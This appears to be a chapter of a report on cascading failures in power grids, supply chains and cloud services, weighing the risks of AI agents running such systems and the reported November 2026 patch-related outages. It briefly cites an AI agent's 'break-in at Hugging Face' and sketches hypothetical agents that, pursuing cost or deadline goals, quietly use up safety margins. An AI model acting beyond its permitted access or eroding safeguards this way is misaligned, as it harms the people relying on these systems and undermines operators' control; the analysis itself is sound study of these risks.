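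Events in Europe on November 4, 2006, showed the value of automatic control. A German grid operator had switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Staff later changed the connections at a substation to relieve another heavily loaded line, but they had not calculated the effect, and the current on that line rose. The line tripped, others followed, and in less than half a minute the grid of continental Europe had split into three parts.

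The western part was suddenly short of about 9,000 megawatts, more than the jump in the car-charger example. Its frequency fell from 50 hertz to about 49 within seconds, until relays stopped the fall by cutting off about 17,000 megawatts of demand. According to the final report by UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, more than 15 million households lost power, but operators reconnected the three parts in 38 minutes and restored normal conditions within two hours. No control-room team could have chosen that quickly which customers to disconnect. Without the relays, more power plants would probably have shut down to protect themselves, and much of western Europe could have needed a black start.

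The relays that stopped the collapse followed fixed rules that engineers had set in advance, and were not AI agents. The case is therefore good evidence for the narrow automatic tools that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but much weaker evidence for giving an agent discretion over how to run the grid.

### When protection spreads the failure

Protective devices also helped cause the emergency in 2006, even though each device's response made sense locally. The grid split because relays disconnected one overloaded line after another, each time pushing more power onto the remaining lines. As the frequency fell, many wind turbines then disconnected automatically under their own protection settings, which deepened the shortage.

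During the 2003 blackout, a relay in Ohio disconnected an important line, Sammis–Star, although there was no short circuit on it. The relay estimated the distance to a short circuit from the voltage and current, and that afternoon's low voltage and heavy current produced the same reading as a distant one. The failure spread far beyond Ohio within minutes. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, power plants disconnected because the voltage was too high, and their disconnection raised it further.

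Defenders of layered protection can reply that engineers learn from these events. After 2003, NERC required utilities to set such relays so that heavy loading alone would not trip them, and European rules now require new generators to stay connected through larger swings in frequency. These changes improved protection, but they came after failures had exposed the bad settings. An agent that ran a grid in a way nobody had tried before could expose more of them.

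Layered protection is therefore a good reason to doubt that one wrong command from an agent would bring down a grid, but it is less reassuring about an agent that slowly uses up the spare capacity the protection depends on.

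## The view that rushed changes and old systems are the main danger

The European grid split in 2006 shortly after staff changed the connections at a substation without calculating the effect. Some people expect most serious infrastructure failures to keep starting this way, when someone hurriedly makes a reasonable change to a system nobody fully understands. They think AI is dangerous mainly because it gives people more changes to make and less time for each one, and that an AI agent's goals and how carefully it weighs harm matter little.

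Their best example is security patches, software updates that remove flaws an attacker could exploit. AI models now find such flaws much faster than people did. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits its Claude Mythos model with finding more than ten thousand of them in existing software. Attackers can use similar models, so they may break into a company's systems while it spends weeks testing a patch. But if the company installs the patch right away, it may break something, especially on an old system whose designers left years ago.

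Banks came under this pressure early. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about Mythos and models like it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The personal finance site Moneywise warned that customers might face temporary outages while banks secured their systems.

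By the autumn there was far more to patch. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed a record 1,400 or so flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America disclosed that month that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Mythos.

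Microsoft's figures count flaws, and one update can fix hundreds of them, so they don't show how many separate changes a bank has to make. But the risk of an outage could grow quickly with the number of changes. Suppose a bank makes ten changes in a weekend, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage is about 10 percent. With 80 changes, it is about 55 percent, even if the staff are just as careful with each one. Changes can also interfere with one another, and 80 changes form 3,160 pairs, compared with 45 for ten. If something breaks on Monday, the engineers have 80 changes to check.

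### The bank and NSA outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a string of technical failures in the United States made this a public dispute. A Microsoft 365 outage and a nationwide halt to flights came first. On Monday, November 16, a failure at JPMorgan Chase disrupted online banking and payments for hours. The next day, NSANet, the internal network that National Security Agency (NSA) staff use for classified information, was offline.

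News reports also listed Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks with outages, but it is unclear whether their own systems failed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, writes that their customers reported delays on transactions involving Chase. If that was the whole problem, a failure at Chase affected customers of several other banks, and Bank of America's patching programme would not explain why its customers had trouble that day.

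Neither Chase nor the NSA mentioned AI in its short explanation. A Chase spokesperson blamed a software bug in hardware systems on the bank's own premises, while an FBI official traced the failure to a software release Chase had rolled out earlier that Monday. The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its critical capabilities kept working, as the Associated Press reported in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026).

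Three people familiar with private conversations told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had instead blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. According to these sources, the banks and agencies knew that attackers had similar tools, hurried to close the gaps, and temporarily overwhelmed their own systems. A congressional official told the paper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than the system was designed for.

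Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave much the same explanation in public. In a statement on November 17, he said AI was creating enormous pressure to patch flaws immediately and often all at once, which strained systems built for a slower pace. He said investigators still had to determine what had happened, but the evidence so far pointed to legitimate security work. A spokesperson for Warner linked botched patches to both the NSA failure and the "banking outages", according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). That is the most specific claim by a named office, but it may come from the same private briefings as the newspaper's account, in which case the two reports are not independent evidence.

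The Trump administration was less consistent. On Monday night, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He was relaying the theory of a technology-industry contact he would not name, who thought programs that write code and fix themselves could overwhelm systems unable to keep up. In the same interview, he called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98 percent certain they were not a cyberattack. On Tuesday, he told reporters that organisations were putting new technology on top of very old computer systems. That explanation is closer to Warner's and doesn't require any AI to have acted by itself.

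Other officials disagreed about how much the failures had in common. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they had distinct causes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said many organisations were patching outdated systems at around the same time, and that taking systems down and bringing them back up sometimes causes such problems. Both could be right. If a bank and an intelligence agency each installed a bad patch, neither failure would have caused the other, but the same wave of newly discovered flaws could have prompted both patches.

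Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent AI critic, blamed AI more directly. In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026), he suggested three causes for the wider run of hacks and breakdowns, none of them patch overload: inexperienced people who use AI to write code they don't understand, agents that act without regard to consequences, and criminals or states that use AI for attacks. He wrote that nobody really knew how much was malice and how much was incompetence, and he told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid. He may be right about the companies, but he did not identify an agent behind any of the outages, and his example of a careless agent was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A few days earlier, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he had written that nobody would be surprised if AI-written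 code had caused the Microsoft outage, which is also a suspicion.

### What had been established by early December

Crosscheck, a little-known fact-checking site, rated the newspaper's claim misleading in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026). It argued that official explanations contradicted the three anonymous sources. This seems too strong for Chase and the NSA. Software releases and routine maintenance can both include security patches, so their statements are compatible with the patch explanation but don't confirm it. Crosscheck's argument is stronger for the halt to flights, which officials eventually blamed on newly installed fibre-optic cable.

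Officials agreed that they saw no sign of a coordinated attack, and repeated this at a House hearing on November 18 (CBS News, *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*). The next day, Warner said there was no evidence of an AI-generated attack (Thompson, 2026, *Warner on recent tech outages*). He also called for a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI...*). The NSA had resolved its outage by November 20.

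No detailed public account of the Chase or NSA failure seems to have appeared by early December, and one may never appear. In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, a newsletter of December 1, Hanna and Muldowney doubted that private companies would publish one, because admitting that AI-written code had failed would weaken the case for their AI investments. They wanted Congress to investigate the air traffic failure, where the public can at least demand answers from a federal agency.

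There is good evidence that organisations were patching much faster than a year earlier, and that Chase's failure began with faulty software. Patches for flaws found by AI could plausibly have caused the failures at Chase and the NSA, but this has not been established. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI agent installed the changes or that AI wrote the faulty code.

### A failure of implementation or a passing phase

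People who accept the patch explanation still disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the problem was "a failure of implementation". He said an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else will break when someone fixes it, and the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Jeff Collins, the head of the technology company WanAware, similarly said that AI finds flaws much faster than people can test and deploy fixes. If they are right, companies with better maps of their systems and faster tests could keep up the pace of patching.

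Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agrees that staff don't always have time to test every update, but he considers this a phase companies have to go through. He expects discoveries and patches to rise to a peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. He compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse.

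The comparison leaves out the important difference that a highway department knows which traffic uses the bridge and can announce the closure, whereas Chase's customers had no warning. A bank that could plan its outages this way would already have solved much of the problem Shah describes.

Old software contains a limited number of flaws, so the workload should shrink if companies fix flaws faster than they add new ones. But each stronger model may find flaws that earlier models missed, and companies are using AI to write new code very quickly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode expects the race between attackers and defenders to continue as models improve. According to *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), Jason Clinton of Anthropic, commenting on a wave of hacks in October, expected things to get much worse before they got better, but thought the bad period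 might last only a year or two.

Hanna and Muldowney think the problem is older than the flood of patches. They blame technical debt, the shortcuts and missing documentation that build up when a company writes software for speed rather than quality. They say the push to adopt AI makes this worse because managers demand more output and cut the staff who know how the old systems work. Such a company could break its systems without shipping any AI-written code. Their explanation fits the reports of struggling legacy systems, but they offer no evidence about staffing at Chase or the NSA. Their explanation also makes a bell curve less likely, since patching a system does not bring back the people who understood it. In *'What the hell is going on?'* (Geller, 2026), a Cybersecurity Dive report, Geller also expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

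### When agents apply the changes themselves

As far as is publicly known, people decided which patches to install in November and AI found the flaws, though its exact role is unclear. Forlini asks whether the tools overstated how serious the flaws were, and whether they recommended changes in bulk that a person then approved without proper checks. If so, the approval was a weak safeguard, but the AI still had no operational control.

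That could change soon, because tools such as Google's CodeMender already find flaws and write fixes for them. Suppose a bank tells an agent to close every serious flaw within 48 hours. The agent tests each patch on a copy of the program it affects and installs it after it passes. By Sunday night it has installed 80. Two of them together slow down an old database that the payment system relies on, and on Monday payments fail. Each installation was sensible on its own, and the agent hurried because of the bank's deadline. People who worry about rushed changes and people who worry about agents doing ordinary tasks would both see this as the accident they had predicted.

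The agent would also remove a limit on the pace of change. Bank of America needed thousands of people for its patching. The time they take is a drawback for the bank, but it also limits how many changes can reach its systems in one night.

However, agents could make rushed changes safer. They could test patches in combination, install them on a few machines first, and undo them if problems appeared. In the hypothetical case of the 80 weekend changes, cutting the risk per change from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the chance of an outage from 55 percent to about 8 percent, slightly less than with ten changes at the old rate. But if the bank then let the agent make 1,000 changes, the chance would rise to about 63 percent. Better testing is also hardest on the oldest systems, where an agent, like the remaining staff, would lack knowledge that was never documented.

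*US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that after the outages, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged Clayton to deploy defensive AI tools and to regulate autonomous agents.

This view tends to overlook some accidents that slower changes and newer systems would not prevent. The grid agent that cut running costs made small adjustments over a month, and it could have done the same on modern, fully documented equipment. Requiring it to wait a day between steps would have delayed the loss of spare capacity, but the grid would still have ended up with too little.

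## How tightly coupled a system must be for a local action to spread

Perrow described tight coupling as a lack of slack, and in a simple case an engineer can calculate how much slack a system needs. Suppose n identical power lines run side by side from a group of power plants to a city, and each carries a fraction u of its capacity. If one line fails, the other n − 1 have to carry its share as well, so the loading on each of them rises to

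nu / (n − 1)

This stays within capacity only if u is at most (n − 1)/n. With five lines, the limit is 80 percent.

Suppose five lines supply a city, each loaded to 70 percent of its rating. If one fails, the other four rise to 87.5 percent and the city keeps its power. An agent with orders to cut costs then raises the loading by one percentage point a week until it reaches 85 percent. The agent checks each line against its rating, and none exceeds it. But if a line fails at 85 percent, the other four jump to 106 percent. Once a relay disconnects one of those, the remaining three are at 142 percent, and soon the city has no lines left. The city lost its protection against a single line failure at the agent's eleventh step, from 80 to 81 percent, which was the same size as the previous ten and passed the same check.

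An N-1 check would have stopped the agent at 80 percent, but it would have approved every step up to that point. The city could survive losing two lines at 60 percent but only one at 80. The agent in the hypothetical regional blackout used up the margin for losing a second line, which the N-1 rule doesn't cover.

### How load moves through a network

On a real network, the load from a failed component doesn't spread evenly over the others. In 2002, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, proposed a simple model of what happens instead:

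1. Every pair of nodes (substations, for example) exchanges one unit of power or data along the shortest route between them. A node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it.
2. Each node has a capacity of (1 + α) times its initial load. The tolerance parameter α is the spare margin.
3. One node fails, and the routes that ran through it shift to other nodes.
4. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, which shifts the routes again. This repeats until no node is overloaded.

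A node starts loaded to 1/(1 + α) of its capacity, which is 83 percent when α is 0.2 and 50 percent when α is 1. In these terms, the agent with the five lines lowered α from 0.43 to 0.18.

In this model, the size of a cascade depends heavily on which node fails and how unevenly load is spread across the network. Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. Losing a random node usually did little. With α at 0.2, losing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. When every node had exactly three links, there was no cascade even with α at 0.05. On a map of the western US grid, losing a single heavily loaded node broke up more than half the network even when every node had twice the capacity it needed.

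Motter and Lai were thinking of deliberate attacks, but their model would give the same result if an agent took a busy substation out of service for maintenance. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (Witthaut and Timme, 2015) showed that in the same model the next links to overload can be far from the one that failed, so an agent that checked only the area around its own action could miss them.

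### How many failures follow from one

A branching model leaves out the map and keeps only the average number of further failures that each failure causes, here called r. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, applied this idea to power grids. One initial failure causes r failures in the next step on average, r² in the step after that, and so on. If r is below 1, the average total is

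1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The last column below gives the chance that the first failure causes no others. Following Dobson and colleagues, we assume that the number of further failures each failure directly causes has a Poisson distribution.

| r | Average total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

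The average cascade is fifty times larger in the last row than in the first, but the share of failures that end harmlessly falls only from 61 to 37 percent. An agent that judged its grid by how most faults turned out would therefore notice only a modest change. If r exceeds 1, a cascade may continue until everything that can fail has failed.

Dobson and colleagues assume that r rises with load, because a heavily loaded component is more likely to fail and more likely to bring down others when it does. At very low load r must be below 1, since nobody would build a grid that collapsed under those conditions. If every component were at its limit, r would be above 1, so there is a critical load somewhere in between. They suggest that operators keep r below a chosen maximum, and acknowledge that this would mean carrying less power and cost money. An agent with orders to cut costs would push the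 load, and therefore r, higher.

A failure can spread through effects too small to notice on any one component. Let r be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. In one model, each failure adds the same small load to every other component. If 1,000 components have loads spread evenly over a range that ends at the failure point, and each failure adds 0.05 percent of that range to every other component, then r is 0.5. If each failure adds 0.09 percent, r is 0.9.

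In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) estimated r from 8,864 automatic line outages that one North American utility recorded over ten years. They treated outages as part of the same cascade if they were no more than an hour apart, and as separate steps if they were more than a minute apart. r averaged 0.29, so each initial outage led to about 1.4 outages in all. It rose from 0.18 at the first step to 0.38 and then 0.52, and levelled off at around 0.75. A cascade that has already gone several steps is therefore much more likely to continue than one that has just begun. They found that reducing r in the early steps does the most to prevent large cascades.

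*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) uses 14 years of outage data to estimate that a cascade has a 0.5 percent chance of reaching ten or more steps. The chance is 1 percent during peak hours and 3.7 percent during storms. Dobson grouped outages by timing alone, so some of the storm figure may come from wind knocking down several lines separately. Most cascades in such data are short and cause no blackout.

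These figures support the view that layered protection would contain an agent's mistakes, at least on this utility's grid under ordinary conditions. But people ran that grid with the usual margins, so we can't infer from the figures what r would be after an agent had spent months trimming those margins.

### When two networks depend on each other

Two systems that each look safe alone can be much less safe when connected. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the branching model to several kinds of outage. Suppose each power failure causes, on average, 0.6 further power failures and 0.3 communications failures, and each communications failure causes 0.6 further communications failures and 0.3 power failures. An engineer who looked only at the power grid would calculate an r of 0.6 and an average total of 2.5 failures,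 but for the two systems together r is 0.9 and the average total is 10.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models an extreme case, in which every node in a power network and a communication network needs a partner in the other network to work. When some power nodes fail at random, their partners in the communication network fail too. This breaks the communication network into pieces, and any node cut off from the largest piece stops working. The partners of those nodes in the power network then fail, which breaks up that network further. The damage goes back and forth until the failures stop or both networks fall apart.

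If each node has four links on average, a single random network keeps a large working core until about 75 percent of its nodes have failed. A coupled pair of such networks collapses at about 39 percent, according to a formula by Buldyrev and colleagues. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops suddenly from about 31 percent to almost none. A single network breaks down more gradually, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). An operator of coupled networks could therefore get much less warning.

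Power engineers have objected that electricity in real grids divides among all the available paths according to physical laws, rather than following the shortest route or passing to the nearest neighbour of a failed node. This objection also applies to Motter and Lai's model. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. The share of connections to generators that each area lost had a correlation of only 0.48 with the size of the blackout in a model of power flow. Many disturbances that left over 90 percent of the connections intact still caused very large blackouts, so a model based only on the grid's layout can underestimate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

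Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested whether linking a power grid more closely to a communication network makes it more fragile. They linked a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communication network of similar shape and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link. They then disabled 5 percent of the nodes at random. In a model like Buldyrev and colleagues', more links made the system more fragile. In two of three models with realistic power flows, more links made it sturdier, because the control centre could detect overloaded lines and cut generation or demand before the lines failed. The exception was the third model, in which a grid node shut down as soon as its communication link failed, a design that Korkali and colleagues consider contrary to normal engineering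 practice.

For AI agents, this result is encouraging but incomplete, because the simulated control centre always chose the best available response. An agent that misread the situation would send harmful commands over the same links. The exception suggests that equipment under an agent's control should keep running safely on its own if the agent fails or loses contact.

Other simulations also suggest that coupling can help. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) found that adding some connections between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70 percent, because the other could absorb extra load. Adding too many connections raised the risk again. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) simulated storm damage to a small test grid and its communications. Cascades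 affected only 18 to 25 components beyond those the storm had hit, though this result depends on the backup equipment the simulation assumed.

### The few lines that matter most

A power grid has too many lines to watch each one closely, but only a few may take part in most cascades. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated the grids of the United States and southern Canada under 46 sets of conditions from 2008 to 2013. In each run, they removed three lines at random, recalculated the power flows, and let overloaded lines heat up until they failed.

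Only 10.8 percent of the links ever failed from overload in any simulation, and about 2 percent of all links accounted for 85 percent of these failures. Under any one set of conditions, usually well below 1 percent of lines were vulnerable. In Texas, the average was 48 out of more than 7,600. Large cascades were disproportionately likely to begin near vulnerable lines. In related work, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades*, found that lines also tend to fail in groups, often surprisingly large ones.

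A grid operator could limit an agent by working out which lines are vulnerable and forbidding it to use up their margin, without restricting what it does elsewhere. But the list of vulnerable lines changes with the season and the level of demand, and the average size of a cascade varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between conditions. An agent that changes the pattern of power flows also changes those conditions, so the list could be out of date if the agent ran the grid in a way that no one had simulated. Yang and colleagues point out that even strengthening the vulnerable lines could make lines elsewhere vulnerable.

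### Why large blackouts are not rarer

Large blackouts happen much more often than the number of small ones would suggest. In North American records, the chance that a blackout exceeds a given size is roughly proportional to one divided by that size, according to *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If one blackout in ten exceeds 1,000 megawatts, then about one in a hundred exceeds 10,000 megawatts. If the chance fell exponentially with size instead, only one in ten billion would.

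Under the same rule, blackouts of 100 to 1,000 megawatts would be ten times as common as those of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts, but each group would cut off the same amount of power in total. The larger blackouts probably do more harm overall, because their indirect costs can be very high, as Dobson and colleagues note. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists studies that found similar tails in New Zealand, China, Norway and Europe as a whole.

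A heavy tail in outage sizes makes it hard to judge an agent by its record. An agent that prevented many small outages but made large ones slightly more likely could look excellent for years and still increase the total harm.

Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes have a heavy tail. In the branching model, cascade sizes have a heavy tail when r reaches 1, so the records could mean that grids sometimes run close to the critical load. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the heavy tail to city sizes. When a cascade splits a grid into islands, the number of customers who lose power depends mainly on the largest city in the affected island, and city sizes also have a heavy tail. Simulations of artificial networks and the German transmission grid supported this explanation. If it is right, a heavy tail doesn't show that a grid is close to runaway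 failure, although an agent that loaded the lines more heavily could still make large blackouts more frequent.

### The bullwhip effect

Supply chains can turn a small change into a large disruption without any component failing. Business schools teach this with the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide weekly how much to order or brew. They pay for unsold stock and pay more for orders they can't fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment usually takes two weeks to arrive.

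Suppose customers start buying eight cases of beer a week instead of four. The retailer's stock runs down while it waits for deliveries, so it orders 12 cases to catch up. The wholesaler sees the retailer's orders triple and asks the distributor for 20, and the factory ends up brewing far more than customers are drinking. When the beer arrives, everyone has too much and orders drop to almost nothing. The swings in orders grow along the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. It is a slow cascade in which each order was a reasonable response to what the business placing it could see.

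Two experiments from 2026 had AI agents play the supply-chain ordering game. In one, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, including GPT-5, and told each agent to minimise its own costs. Customer demand varied at random, but its long-run pattern was known and didn't change, so the agents had no trend to follow. The variance of orders still rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain, whereas a simple formula based on recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. However, the agents' orders were much steadier than those of people in earlier experiments, and became steadier still when the agents could see one another's stock.

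*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi et al., 2026) compared AI agents with more than 100 students who had played the same game. In the best set-up, the agents' costs were up to 80 percent lower, but results varied widely between identical runs. With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the average cost over 30 runs was 3,927 and the highest was 8,644. Even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, the agents' orders varied between runs, and the variation grew along the chain and over time. Taking the model's most common answer from up to 100 attempts didn't help, which suggests that the main problem was the lack of a sound ordering policy rather than random slips.

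Long and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, to play better. When they trained a separate copy for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than it had without training. When they trained one shared model on the experience of all four positions, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the worst from 2,847 to 1,353.

Long and colleagues read this as strong support for the idea that agents with partial goals do badly together, but training in the successful version also scored each decision by the costs of the position that made it. That version differed mainly in that the four positions shared one model and learned from one another's experience. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about partial goals than it first appears, and it shows a benefit of shared models to weigh against the risk that agents that share a model all make the same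 mistake.

A simple spending cap also lowered Qwen's average cost by 22 percent and its worst cost by 45 percent, without any training. Long and colleagues warn that a cap is hard to set in practice, because a loose one does little and a tight one can prevent a sensible response to a real surge in demand.

In both experiments, the agents did better than people in important ways, so neither suggests that letting agents do the ordering would make a typical supply chain less stable. The models were also small or fairly old by late 2026, and Long and colleagues found that newer models generally did much better. But the experiments do show that capable agents can still amplify one another's decisions when each sees only part of the chain.

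### Margin, speed, shared dependencies and reach

An operator deciding what to let an agent do would need to know how much margin the system has, how fast failures spread, what its parts have in common, and how many components one command can reach.

Margin has to be defined for the whole system. A limit on each line's loading would have let the agent with the five lines load them to 85 percent. A requirement that the system survive the loss of any two lines would have kept loading at or below 60 percent, though the lines would have carried less power.

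The branching model leaves out time, so systems with the same r can pose very different dangers. With r at 0.9, a supply chain in which each step takes two weeks might give managers months to notice and correct a mistake, while a power grid could go through the whole cascade in minutes.

Dependencies shared by several parts of the system, such as a communication network or a weather forecast, can make both r and the number of initial failures larger than an engineer would estimate by looking at each part separately.

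An agent that can change many components at once can cause widespread damage even when failures barely spread. In the branching model, a command that causes k failures at once leads to k/(1 − r) failures in total. At the utility's average r of 0.29, one failure leads to a total of about 1.4, while a command that disconnects 40 lines leads to about 56, and probably more, because r rises as a cascade grows. Limiting how many components an agent can change at once helps even if nobody knows r. If one machine's failure never affected another in a cloud network, r would be zero, but a bad instruction sent to 10,000 machines could still take down all of them.

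## What automated changes have done to global computer networks

In a large computer network, one instruction can reach thousands of machines within seconds, and automatic controls respond to failures before an engineer has read the first alert. Six outages between July 2024 and November 2026 show how this can go wrong. None of them is known to have involved an AI agent pursuing a goal. The software followed fixed rules, and each outage began with an existing fault, such as a hidden defect or a bad installation, so these were not collapses in which everything worked as designed. But in most of them, automation that was working as intended turned a small fault into a large outage.

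### An empty address record at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a failure at its data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services for more than 14 hours. It interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming and took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of numerical addresses. The right addresses change constantly as AWS adds and removes equipment, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program,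 the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so updates continue if one fails.

That night, two Enactors got in each other's way. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it to one address after another. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner keeps writing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 130 and quickly applies it everywhere.
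3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 130 with plan 100. Its check is long out of date.
4. Enactor B finishes by deleting plans much older than its own. One of these is plan 100, which is now in use.

The deletion left DynamoDB's address record empty and every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. AWS did not explain the delays that led to the deletion.

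Engineers call this kind of defect a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS could correct the code, as with an ordinary bug. But each Enactor took sensible steps given what it had checked, and testing one Enactor on its own would not have exposed the problem.

The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m. Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes, and many leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt went back into the queue.

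AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines to clear their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new machines. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, regularly check each machine's health and stop using any that fail. They were now checking new machines that had not yet received their settings, so working machines failed one check, passed the next, and went in and out of service. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the working machines back. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m.

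### Load moved onto healthy servers at Microsoft

A year later, automation spread a failure through most of a worldwide server fleet. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes how Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, failed on November 12, 2026. Connections to Exchange pass through gateway servers, and a Windows change for those servers contained a hidden defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load.

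Microsoft began releasing the change in July, spread it around the world over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months, according to the company's preliminary findings, reported in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The defect made many processes wait for the same locked resource, a problem that was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft's laboratories had used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic.

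Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service as North America reached its daily peak. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had also moved automatically onto the gateway about 15 hours before the outage. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled all three conditions together.

When the first servers stopped responding, traffic management software sent their work to healthy ones, as designed. Losing 14 percent of the servers raises the load on each of the others by 16 percent, and losing half doubles it. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive, and if traffic had stayed constant, the rest would have faced over five times their normal load. Barriers meant to keep the failure within one region did not work, because of what Microsoft called a separate issue. Within about an hour, users in 74 countries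 and territories had reported problems, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026).

Engineers took about three hours to find that missing servers, not extra traffic, had caused the high load. They restarted servers, but waiting requests overwhelmed the servers again. The automated recovery system could not handle so many failures, and the usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly undo one that was months old. Teams and some other services could move to a second gateway, but Exchange was too large to move. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that engineers began releasing a fix about 15 hours after the outage started and brought servers back in batches. Each affected server needed a restart both before and after the fix. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, by the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft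 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing 14 percent to an unrelated issue from the day before, while its final report attributed it to planned maintenance. If the final report is right, somebody deliberately reduced the spare capacity and had good reason to think it was safe. The hypothetical grid agent that cut running costs did much the same thing.

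Microsoft's final report also says the change "was not caused by AI tooling", in response to suspicion that AI-written code was responsible. Microsoft sells such tools and gave no details, so the only support for this is its word, though no public evidence contradicts it.

### A router in Arkansas and US air traffic

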